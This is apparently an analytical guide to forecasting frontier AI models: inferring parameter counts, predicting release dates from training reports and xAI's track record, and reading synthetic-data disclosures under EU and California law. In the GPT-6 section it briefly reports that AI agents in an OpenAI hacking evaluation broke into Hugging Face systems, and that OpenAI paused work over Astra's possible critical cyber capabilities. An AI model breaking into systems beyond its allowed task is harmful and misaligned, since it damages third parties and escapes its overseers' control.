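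Even if the exchange rate is wrong, the charts show the same model scoring 20% or 80% depending on how long it reasons, a difference that its parameter count cannot explain.

### How frontier sizes changed after GPT-4

If the estimates from speed and price are roughly right, the leading models of late 2024 were better than GPT-4 despite being several times smaller. Erdil gives several reasons why models shrank. Demand surged after ChatGPT, which made running costs more important. Developers moved from the 2020 scaling advice to the 2022 advice, which favours smaller models. Reasoning models write many tokens that the user never sees, so fast generation became more valuable. Developers could also use extra compute to generate better training data, or train small models to imitate large ones.

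Meta's Llama models, whose sizes are known, show that capability can improve with no change in size. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had a 70-billion-parameter version, but Meta raised the training data from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens. The newer model took 7.5 times as much compute to train and was far better.

Training small models to imitate larger ones may have mattered less than Erdil suggests. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed open models with their originals and found that pruning and distillation usually lowered density. But closed developers may have better techniques, or may train their smaller models for much longer after compressing them.

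GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of a large model that disappointed. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model yet, without giving a parameter count. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed that OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Claude Sonnet model. OpenAI's launch results fit the split between knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.5 beat the small reasoning model o3-mini on SimpleQA's factual questions (62.5% to 15%) but did worse on AIME's math problems (36.7% to 87.3%).

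Greater size still seems to have helped GPT-4.5. It beat GPT-4o on AIME, 36.7% to 9.3%, and neither model had o3-mini's training in long reasoning. That training seems to have brought a larger gain than size did, at lower cost. GPT-5 followed that summer, with less training compute than GPT-4.5 and better results.

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, because the change in scaling advice could happen only once and better chips make larger models affordable. Open models did get larger again. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters. By August 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been released with 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion.

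The direction is less clear for closed models. By Musk's figures, Grok went from 3 trillion parameters down to 0.5 trillion, then up to 1.5 trillion. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on Li's recall test, and GPT-5.5 then jumped by about 10 points. Li interprets this as several models of similar size followed by a much bigger one. Refusals could explain some of the small differences, but probably not the jump.

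Estimates of how fast the largest models have grown depend heavily on the starting point. The consultancy Omdia estimates growth of only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). Growth from Google's Switch Transformer, a very sparse 2021 research model with about 1.7 trillion parameters, to Kimi K3 works out at 10% a year. Starting from Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters from the same year, gives nearly 40%. None of these figures includes closed models with unpublished sizes.

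### Sizes against index scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a direct comparison of some leading models, although every size here is leaked or estimated. The scores are from Epoch AI, with uncertainty ranges where it gives them. The size ranges are 90% prediction intervals.

| Model | Release | Index score | Size in trillions | Source of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 1.8 | Leak |
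| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 0.4 | Erdil |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) | Li |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 0.6 (0.2–2.0) | Li |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 2.4 (0.7–7.6) | Li |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 5.3 (1.7–17.1) | Li |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 3.5 (1.1–11.2) | Li |

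The two best models also have the two highest size estimates. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 have similar estimates and scored 24 points apart, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat GPT-5 with an estimated size less than a third as large. Release date puts all seven models in the right order, partly because most of them set a record when they came out and so had to score higher than the earlier ones.

Models with known sizes are easier to judge. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists open models that run on a MacBook Pro, with their scores on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

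| Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 355 billion | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 31 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 23 |

Gemma 4, the newest of the three, beats a model four times its size by 8 points and comes within 2 points of one nearly 14 times its size. Over two years, the best score available on such a laptop rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's memory limited model size.

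Very large open models haven't caught up with the closed leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on a version of its index that covers cybersecurity. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). If Epoch AI also tested Kimi K3, its 2.8 trillion parameters didn't make it the best open model. Several open developers had passed 1 trillion parameters by then, so size alone is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

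### Training compute, benchmarks and time horizons

Training compute is a better signal than size because it also reflects the number of training tokens. But it doesn't reflect improvements in method, which is how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Compute is also hard to measure from outside the company. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and labels many of the estimates as low-precision. It estimated the compute for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, so using those estimates to predict the same scores would be circular.

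Sometimes a second source allows a rough check. The list gives an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would take about 25 million hours on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed, or $50 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

Benchmarks measure capability directly, and the best ones have fairly small errors. GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Claude Fable 5 scores less than 1 point higher, so the index can't be used to tell which model is better. Benchmarks have other weaknesses, such as leaked questions, scores that approach the maximum, and results that depend on how long the tester lets a model reason.

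METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This is closer to useful work than an exam score, but the estimates are uncertain because few test tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. In November 2025, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

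One way to compare these errors is to convert them into months of progress:

- **Training compute:** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at four to five times a year, with little data on closed models since early 2025. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is therefore off by five to six months.
- **Epoch Capabilities Index:** The best score rose by about 0.9 points a month from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, so 3 points equal about three months.
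- **Time horizon:** METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the central estimate, or about 15 months of progress at that rate.

Size isn't on the list because it hasn't followed a steady trend since GPT-4. Without such a trend, nobody can convert a factor-of-two error in a parameter count into months of progress.

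Direct tests require access to the model, and a forecaster often has to judge one that isn't out yet. Even then, the trend in earlier scores is a strong alternative to a rumoured size. In December 2025, a forecaster could have drawn a straight line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro and extended it by six months, which gives a top score of about 160 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the forecast would have missed by about 2 points without using any parameter counts. This is a single, favourable example, but a size report should at least improve on such a forecast before anyone relies on it. A credible report of an unusually large jump in size could justify raising the forecast slightly, and raising it more for factual knowledge.

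### Size in the EU AI Act

European law also treats size as one piece of evidence among several. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. An annex lists criteria for deciding which models qualify. The number of parameters comes first, and the others include the data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

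However, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk only if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. No parameter count triggers this presumption. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission and can argue against the classification. Of the two 1-trillion-parameter models compared earlier, the one with 150 billion active parameters would exceed the threshold, with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the one with 32 billion would stay below it, with 5.8 × 10^24.

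DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the model would cross the threshold if those stages added about 3%.

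## Predicting a release date from training reports

After judging how capable an unreleased model will be, a forecaster still has to estimate when it will be released. Most news about training covers an early stage of the work, so the forecaster needs to know which stages remain and how long they usually take.

### From the start of training to release

| Stage | What happens | What can delay it |
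|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text | Chip failures, or fewer chips than planned |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shape its skills and behaviour | Weak results, security problems |
| Safety tests | Staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | A result that calls for extra precautions |
| Government access | Officials test the model before launch | A request to limit the launch |
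| Serving capacity | The developer sets aside enough chips to answer users | A shortage of chips |
| Commercial decision | Managers choose the date, price and name | A rival's launch, or a better model on the way |

The stages overlap. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, while some of its training continued. "Finished training" can mean either that pretraining is over or that the model is nearly ready to launch.

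GPT-4 is the best-documented case. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model finished training in August 2022, and Wallstreetcn gives the day as 8 August, based on a post shared by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months later, on 14 March 2023, and said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned.

Recent gaps have been much shorter. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* described a March 2026 memo in which Altman expected a strong model within "a few weeks". OpenAI had reportedly just finished pretraining the model, codenamed Spud, and planned to shut down its video app Sora partly to free up chips for it. Spud became GPT-5.5, judging by the title of a Brockman interview listed in Gwern's *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman,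 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only six weeks after GPT-5.4.

| Model | Training milestone | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training, 8 August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished pretraining, by late March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | About a month |
| Grok 4.5 | Finished training, late May or early June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 4 to 6 weeks |
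| GPT-6 Astra | Finished pretraining, about July 2026 (outside estimate) | 3 September 2026 | 1 to 2 months |

Size doesn't explain these differences. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters and Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion, according to Musk, yet GPT-4 took at least five times as long to be released after training ended. A forecaster who expected every model to take as long as GPT-4 would have ruled out an April release for Spud.

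A recent gap between initial training and release at the same company is a better guide. In mid-July 2026, Musk said that xAI's new model with about 2 trillion parameters would finish its initial training the following week, according to Jin (2026), in *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* ("It is definitely better than Grok 4.5 and may overtake Kimi"). That week was 20 to 26 July, so adding the four to six weeks Grok 4.5 took gives a release between 17 August and 6 September. This forecast would have been slightly too early, because at the start of September Musk was promising the model for about 12 September. A forecast based on GPT-4 would have been further off, at February 2027.

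### How long pretraining takes

When a developer has announced the start of a run but not its end, the forecaster can estimate its length:

**pretraining time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

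Take the model from the first section, with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, which needs 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. On 100,000 chips, the run takes:

1.8 × 10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 450,000 seconds, or 5.2 days

On 20,000 chips, the same run takes 26 days. The size and the number of tokens haven't changed, so neither can fix the duration.

A rumoured total parameter count leaves even more room for error. Here are the results for that model and for two versions of a 10-trillion-parameter model, all trained on 30 trillion tokens:

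| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 20,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters | 1.8 × 10^25 | 26 days | 5 days |
| 10 trillion total, about 3% active | 5.5 × 10^25 | 80 days | 16 days |
| 10 trillion total, all active | 1.8 × 10^27 | 7 years | 17 months |

No developer would plan a seven-year run, so the last row mainly shows that a dense model of that size would need far more chips or far fewer tokens.

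The leaked details of GPT-4 fit the formula. Nvidia's A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. If 25,000 of them ran for 100 days and performed 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, their utilisation was 33%. That is plausible, but it shows only that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another.

Outsiders rarely know how many chips a run uses. Quartz (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 was trained on "tens of thousands" of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which could mean 20,000 or 90,000. Knowing the size of the data centre wouldn't give them the number either, because a site can divide its chips among several runs and customers. In April 2026 Musk said that xAI's Colossus II was training seven models at once, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* ("Just how strong can Grok 5 be?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Colossus II also supplies computing power to Anthropic, under agreements that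 cover about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

The formula gives a minimum training time, because chips break down and engineers sometimes have to restart a run from an earlier point. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes into generating practice answers and running the tasks.

### Dating a run from what the model knows

Once a model is available, its knowledge gives a clue to when pretraining took place. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers often state one, but outsiders can also measure it:

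1. Write equally difficult questions about events in each month, such as election results and deaths of public figures.
2. Turn off web search and put the questions to the model.
3. Plot the share of correct answers by month and look for the drop.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the questions for each month up to December, then 50% for January, 20% for February and 5% for March. If guessing would give 5%, the data probably ends in February, and pretraining must have continued until at least then.

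The measured date is often a little too early. People keep writing about an event for months or years, so when a developer collects its data, the previous month's events have had little coverage and the model may not learn them. Questions about scheduled events make the date too late, since a model can know where the next Olympics will be without any data from that year.

Continued training is a bigger problem. A developer can take a model it pretrained two years ago, train it on newer text and release it with a recent cutoff. The forecaster would wrongly conclude that the developer had just finished a new pretraining run. A two-step drop in the accuracy plot is a warning sign. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% in mid-2024, stays there until early 2026 and then falls to the level of guessing, the developer may have added a small amount of recent text to an old model. Post-training can also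 teach a model scattered recent facts.

Reports conflict on whether GPT-5.5 has a new base model. Wallstreetcn carried the claim that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024, and had built everything up to GPT-5.5 on a base from that era. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI finished pretraining Spud in March 2026. A recent knowledge cutoff would fit both accounts, since continued training on an old base would also produce one. The jump Li measured in GPT-5.5's recall of obscure facts is better evidence for a new and larger base.

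OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, about four months before the model's release. Thompson's page *GPT 6* estimates that training began around January and that pretraining ended around July. If that is right, OpenAI added text written after training had started. The cutoff would then show when the newest data was written, and a forecaster who read it as the start of training would date that start about four months too late.

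### The record of xAI's predicted dates

Musk often gives release dates along with parameter counts, so his predictions can be compared with the actual release dates. The predictions below are all for Grok models from xAI, which changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026.

| Prediction | Predicted release | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: Grok 5 | First quarter of 2026 | Not released by 7 December 2026 | More than 8 months |
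| April 2026: a 1.5-trillion-parameter model | In 4 to 5 weeks | Grok 4.5 released 8 July | At least a month |
| Early June 2026: the same model | Mid-June | Grok 4.5 released 8 July | About 3 weeks |
| July 2026: Grok 4.6 | About 7 August | Released 12 August | 5 days |
| July 2026: Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion parameters | Late August or early September | Rescheduled to about 12 September | About a week or more |

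The April prediction is the weakest entry because it comes from a social media post that gentic.news described. *Musk's Big AI Week* (Tech Times, 2026) reported on 9 June that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model had finished training and that xAI aimed to release it in the middle of the month. On 28 June, Musk instead announced that Grok 4.5 had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla and that reinforcement learning was still improving it (Prokerala, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). The public launch followed ten days later, as Axios reported, although European Union users had to wait longer.

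In the same announcement, Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. The August release, Grok 4.6, didn't fit that description because xAI made it partly by training the previous model for longer, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). xAI didn't have to pretrain a new base, which probably helps explain why Grok 4.6's date was the most accurate of the five.

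tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* gave the July dates for both models. At the start of September, Musk said that Grok 4.7 would come out in ten days, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. An August forecast for the 2-trillion-parameter model was therefore wrong, even though xAI had expected to finish the initial training in July. By 7 December, xAI was testing several versions of Grok 4.8, so the version numbers had advanced more slowly than a monthly schedule would require.

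Training reports have been least reliable for predicting when the largest models will be released. In April 2026, Musk said that two of the seven models in training had 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. Eight months later, neither had been released as Grok 5. On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 5 might need another two or three months, which would put its release in January or February 2027, nine to ten months late.

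凤凰网 describes two changes that could explain some of the delay. In August, SpaceX planned to train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in 25 years, so the training data was apparently still changing four months after the model was due. The company also spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models. Musk hasn't given either as the reason, and the delay could instead have come from the difficulty of training a 6-trillion-parameter model.

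Every missed prediction in the table was too early. The five predictions aren't independent, because they come from one company and two of them concern the same model, but they support treating a date from Musk as close to the earliest possible release date. They also suggest that his forecasts become more accurate as fewer stages remain. The predictions that missed by months came before the model had finished training, while those that missed by days or weeks mostly came near or after that point.

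### GPT-6 and the August rumour

The rumours that GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters also predicted its release in August 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days after the predicted month ended.

OpenAI has explained much of what slowed Astra down. In July, AI agents running one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, which halted some of Astra's training. It used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

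Astra's own test results caused the second delay. OpenAI's safety rules set a "Critical" threshold for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

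Wallstreetcn repeated the August prediction three days after this announcement, so its source already knew about the slowdown. On 18 August many of Astra's workloads were still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but now considered the safeguards sufficient and would make the model available soon.

A two-week pause is more than enough to explain a three-day miss, but OpenAI never published its original date, so outsiders can't know the total delay. The pauses are also easy to mix up. *GPT 6* lists a pause in reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August, but OpenAI described its two-week pause as already over on 18 August. The run that restarted on 28 August was a separate, larger one for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI had held back for longer. A forecaster who thought the first release depended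 on that run would have expected a much later date.

The predicted date was nearly right, but that is only weak evidence for the rumoured size. Someone could have learned the launch plan from marketing staff without knowing the parameter count, or guessed the date from OpenAI's recent releases.

Scoring a prediction also requires an exact definition of the event. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in phases, and at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. A forecast should therefore say whether "release" means access for the first customers, access for all paying users or the availability of every feature. It should also name the model. Lao Guo's Learning Space falsely reported that GPT-6 "Spud" came out on 14 April. Spud's real release was only nine days away from that date, but the model was GPT-5.5.

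One of the August rumours, from Wallstreetcn's source, was that Doug would be released by November. We can't judge whether that was correct until someone establishes which model had that name.

### Government access and models kept internal

Until 2026, a forecaster could mostly assume that a US developer would release a finished model when it chose to. That June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. This access could add a month to the schedule if it starts only after the developer completes its own tests, but it may add nothing if the two run at the same time.

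The framework is formally voluntary, but the government has other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the combination of the voluntary framework and these powers as licensing in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Quartz reported that the model was due to become widely available on 9 July. Parameter counts and training reports would not have helped predict these dates.

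A finished model may also never come out. On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model fell short on safety. Anyone who knew that GPT-6.1 was complete and added the usual month or two would have predicted a release that didn't happen.

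Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. A developer can benefit from an unreleased model by using it for research or coding, so a large investment in training doesn't guarantee a launch. But OpenAI released Astra within a month of announcing that it might be Critical, so a serious safety finding doesn't always mean a long delay.

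### Updating a forecast when a report appears

The calculation used earlier for GPT-6's rumoured size also works for release dates. All the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 20% chance of release within the next 30 days, and a rumour then appears that its launch is near. If such a rumour is twice as likely when a release is that close as when it is not, the chance rises to 33%, but a release within 30 days is still less likely than not.

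Rumours about a famous model are less informative because they are common whether or not a release is near. If a rumour would appear in 90% of cases when a release is near and in 80% when it isn't, seeing one raises the chance of a near release only from about 20% to 22%.

A public statement from the developer can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the chance of a release within 30 days is 33% before the developer writes that it has finished its safety tests and plans to release the model soon. If that statement is ten times as likely when a release is within 30 days as when it isn't, the chance rises to 83%. OpenAI published such a statement on 1 September and released the model two days later.

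The starting probability of a release matters as much as how far a training report changes it. If a developer releases some new model every six weeks, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then on a randomly chosen day the chance that its next release is at most 30 days away is 30 ÷ 42, or 71%. A rumour that "something new" is coming this month would probably turn out to be right even if its author had invented it. A rumour that names the model and the date is riskier for its author, and more informative if the same source has been right before.

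A forecast over a longer period needs a separate probability that the developer never releases the model. If a finished model has an 85% chance of ever being released, and a 60% chance of coming out within three months if it is released, the chance of a release within three months is 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%. Ignoring the possibility that it is never released would give 60%.

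## Establishing whether a model was trained on model-generated data

The second chain of inference starts from a report that a developer trained its model on AI output. Such a report needs the same checks as a parameter count, plus a check of what "AI output" refers to, because the term can mean at least five different things.

### Five kinds of generated data

| Kind | Example | Does it form a loop? |
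|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a stronger model | A small model trains on a large model's answers | Only if the student goes on to teach its successor |
| Rewriting of human text | A model turns a forum thread into a textbook exercise | Only if each new model rewrites text for the next |
| The model's own answers, kept after checking | A model writes eight solutions and the developer keeps the correct ones | Yes |
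| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | A model tries a coding task, and training strengthens whatever passed the tests | Yes |
| AI-written web text collected by accident | A crawler picks up chatbot answers that someone posted | Yes, but nobody controls or checks it |

Checking a model's answers makes them more valuable as training data because the model can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones without an answer key. Suppose a model solves a certain type of maths problem in 25% of its attempts. In eight independent attempts at each problem, it will find at least one correct solution to about 90% of them (1 − 0.75^8). The developer discards the wrong solutions and trains the model on the right ones, and the improved model can then try harder problems.

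Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of attempts, but the developer usually doesn't store them as a dataset. The developer uses each batch to update the model, then generates a new batch. A developer could therefore report little synthetic data even if it trained heavily on its model's own output.

If a company trains a small model on GPT-4's answers, GPT-4 doesn't change and the process can end there, so distillation from a fixed teacher is not a loop. Training on human text that a model has rewritten depends even less on earlier models, because most of the facts still come from people.

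### Technical reports with quantities

Developers of open models provide the best evidence, since they often state which model generated the data and sometimes how much it produced. These figures come from the developers' own technical reports:

| Model or dataset | Who generated the data | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | Mainly OpenAI's GPT-4 models | 40% of training tokens written by models, plus 15% rewritten web text | Pretraining |
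| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia, 2024) | Mixtral-8x7B, then early versions of Nemotron-4 | Over 98% of the alignment data | Post-training |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia, 2024) | Mainly Mistral NeMo 12B | 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | An earlier stage of R1, and DeepSeek-V3 | About 800,000 examples | Post-training |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Qwen2.5 models | "Trillions" out of 36 trillion tokens | Pretraining |
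| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | An unnamed language model | Rewritten text, share of the 15.5 trillion tokens not given | Pretraining |

Even a precise share of generated data can mislead, because it depends on whether repeats are counted. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, 55% of them synthetic or rewritten, but it reached that share by repeating the material. The fully synthetic part contained only 290 billion unique tokens, each used almost 14 times, and the rewritten part contained another 290 billion, each used about five times. Without repeats, generated text made up 580 billion of roughly 3.3 trillion tokens, or 18%. Both percentages are slightly low because Microsoft counted some model-written code in a separate category.

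The 98% figure for Nemotron-4 is also easy to misquote, because it is the synthetic share of the data used for alignment, not of the 9 trillion pretraining tokens. Alignment is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave well, and Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples for it. Nvidia generated the first round of training dialogues with Mixtral, trained an early version of Nemotron-4 on them, and then used that version to generate better dialogues for the next. This is a documented synthetic-data loop, though it was short and covered only post-training.

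The Qwen3 report gives a vaguer figure for generated data, "trillions" of tokens. That must mean at least 2 trillion, or about 6% of the total, but it could be far more. Alibaba also extracted trillions of tokens from PDF-like documents and used Qwen2.5 to clean up the text. Whether that counts as generated data depends on how much of the text the model changed.

Training data that a model generated for itself can also be used to distill it into other models. About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek-R1 were reasoning answers that an earlier stage of R1 had written and DeepSeek had checked. DeepSeek then used the full set to train small Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, R1's 2026 successor, learned from several specialist models, all of which DeepSeek had built.

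### System cards and EU training summaries

Closed developers are less specific in their model cards, sometimes called system cards. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for Claude 4, released in May 2025, in which Anthropic lists "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among its training data sources. That could mean text by Claude, text by employees or both. Anthropic's *Model training notice* uses almost the same phrase. It also lists inputs and outputs that users submit as feedback or allow Anthropic to use, so some of Claude's replies can enter its training data.

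Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro lists "AI-generated synthetic data" among its training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentions public data, partners' data and material from users, trainers and researchers, but not synthetic data.

European law has since produced better evidence. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template has a section on data sources that includes synthetic data. Providers must state whether they created such data for training and name any generating models that are on the market. OpenAI has given these answers:

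| Model | Date of summary | OpenAI models named as generators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Not given here | GPT-5, o-series models and GPT-4 family models |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |

The entries come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Together they document that GPT-5.4 produced training data for GPT-5.5, which in turn produced training data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI introduces each list with "including", so other models may have contributed.

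OpenAI also uses specialised internal models and other companies' models to generate data, such as when human examples are scarce. It names none of these models and describes them in the same words in all three documents, so a reader can't tell whether their role grew between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.

The only figure for text is a ticked box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" in total. The template doesn't require the provider to report how many of those tokens a model wrote. This makes sense given the law's purpose. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the law is meant to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A publisher wants to know whether OpenAI used its articles, and has less reason to care how much text GPT-5.5 wrote.

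In the GPT-5.5 summary, OpenAI also states that it did not make the model by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier one. This outweighs the anonymous claim, carried by Wallstreetcn, that GPT-5.5 still used a base from the era of GPT-4o, because OpenAI made the statement formally to European regulators and the public.

The dates also suggest that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to generate data before releasing the model to the public in March 2026, because OpenAI gives February as the latest date for GPT-5.5's data. However, OpenAI writes only that "some data" was no later than February, so other data may have come later.

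Google writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that it relied on the publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. The document covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to the later Gemini 3.5 Flash. No Gemini 3 model was publicly available while Google was training the first one, so the statement probably describes later members of the family, or else a version that Google used internally before launch. Google adds that it "may use" fine-tuned internal models too, which doesn't confirm that it did.

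Regulators could begin enforcing the requirement on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most of the summaries it had graded earned about a C for transparency and less for usefulness. The researchers criticised vague wording, including in answers on synthetic data. They noted that Anthropic publishes separate summaries for models in the same family, which makes it easier to see how the models differ. For example, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers only Claude Opus 5. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the researchers found a summary.

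These documents are little help in forecasting a release. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.5 three months after the model came out, and dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra one day before launch.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, lists the 12 topics that a summary must cover, including whether the developer used synthetic data generation. Developers must also give the number of data points, but they may give a general range and don't have to count synthetic data separately.

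OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is only a few paragraphs long. It describes all the company's systems together and puts their datasets at "trillions of tokens". Its only sentence on generated data, "We also develop our systems using synthetic data," would be true whether 1% or 60% of the training text was synthetic.

Anthropic's filing is longer and answers the topics one by one. It also lists synthetic data as a general category, according to Goodwin, and neither company identifies specific datasets. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that the filing doesn't meet the law's requirements. For example, it describes datasets of "billions of tokens", although Meta had used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Johnston also ran the filing through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified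 the whole document as AI-generated. Even if Pangram is right, the filing could still be accurate, and Johnston thinks it may be the best of those by leading developers.

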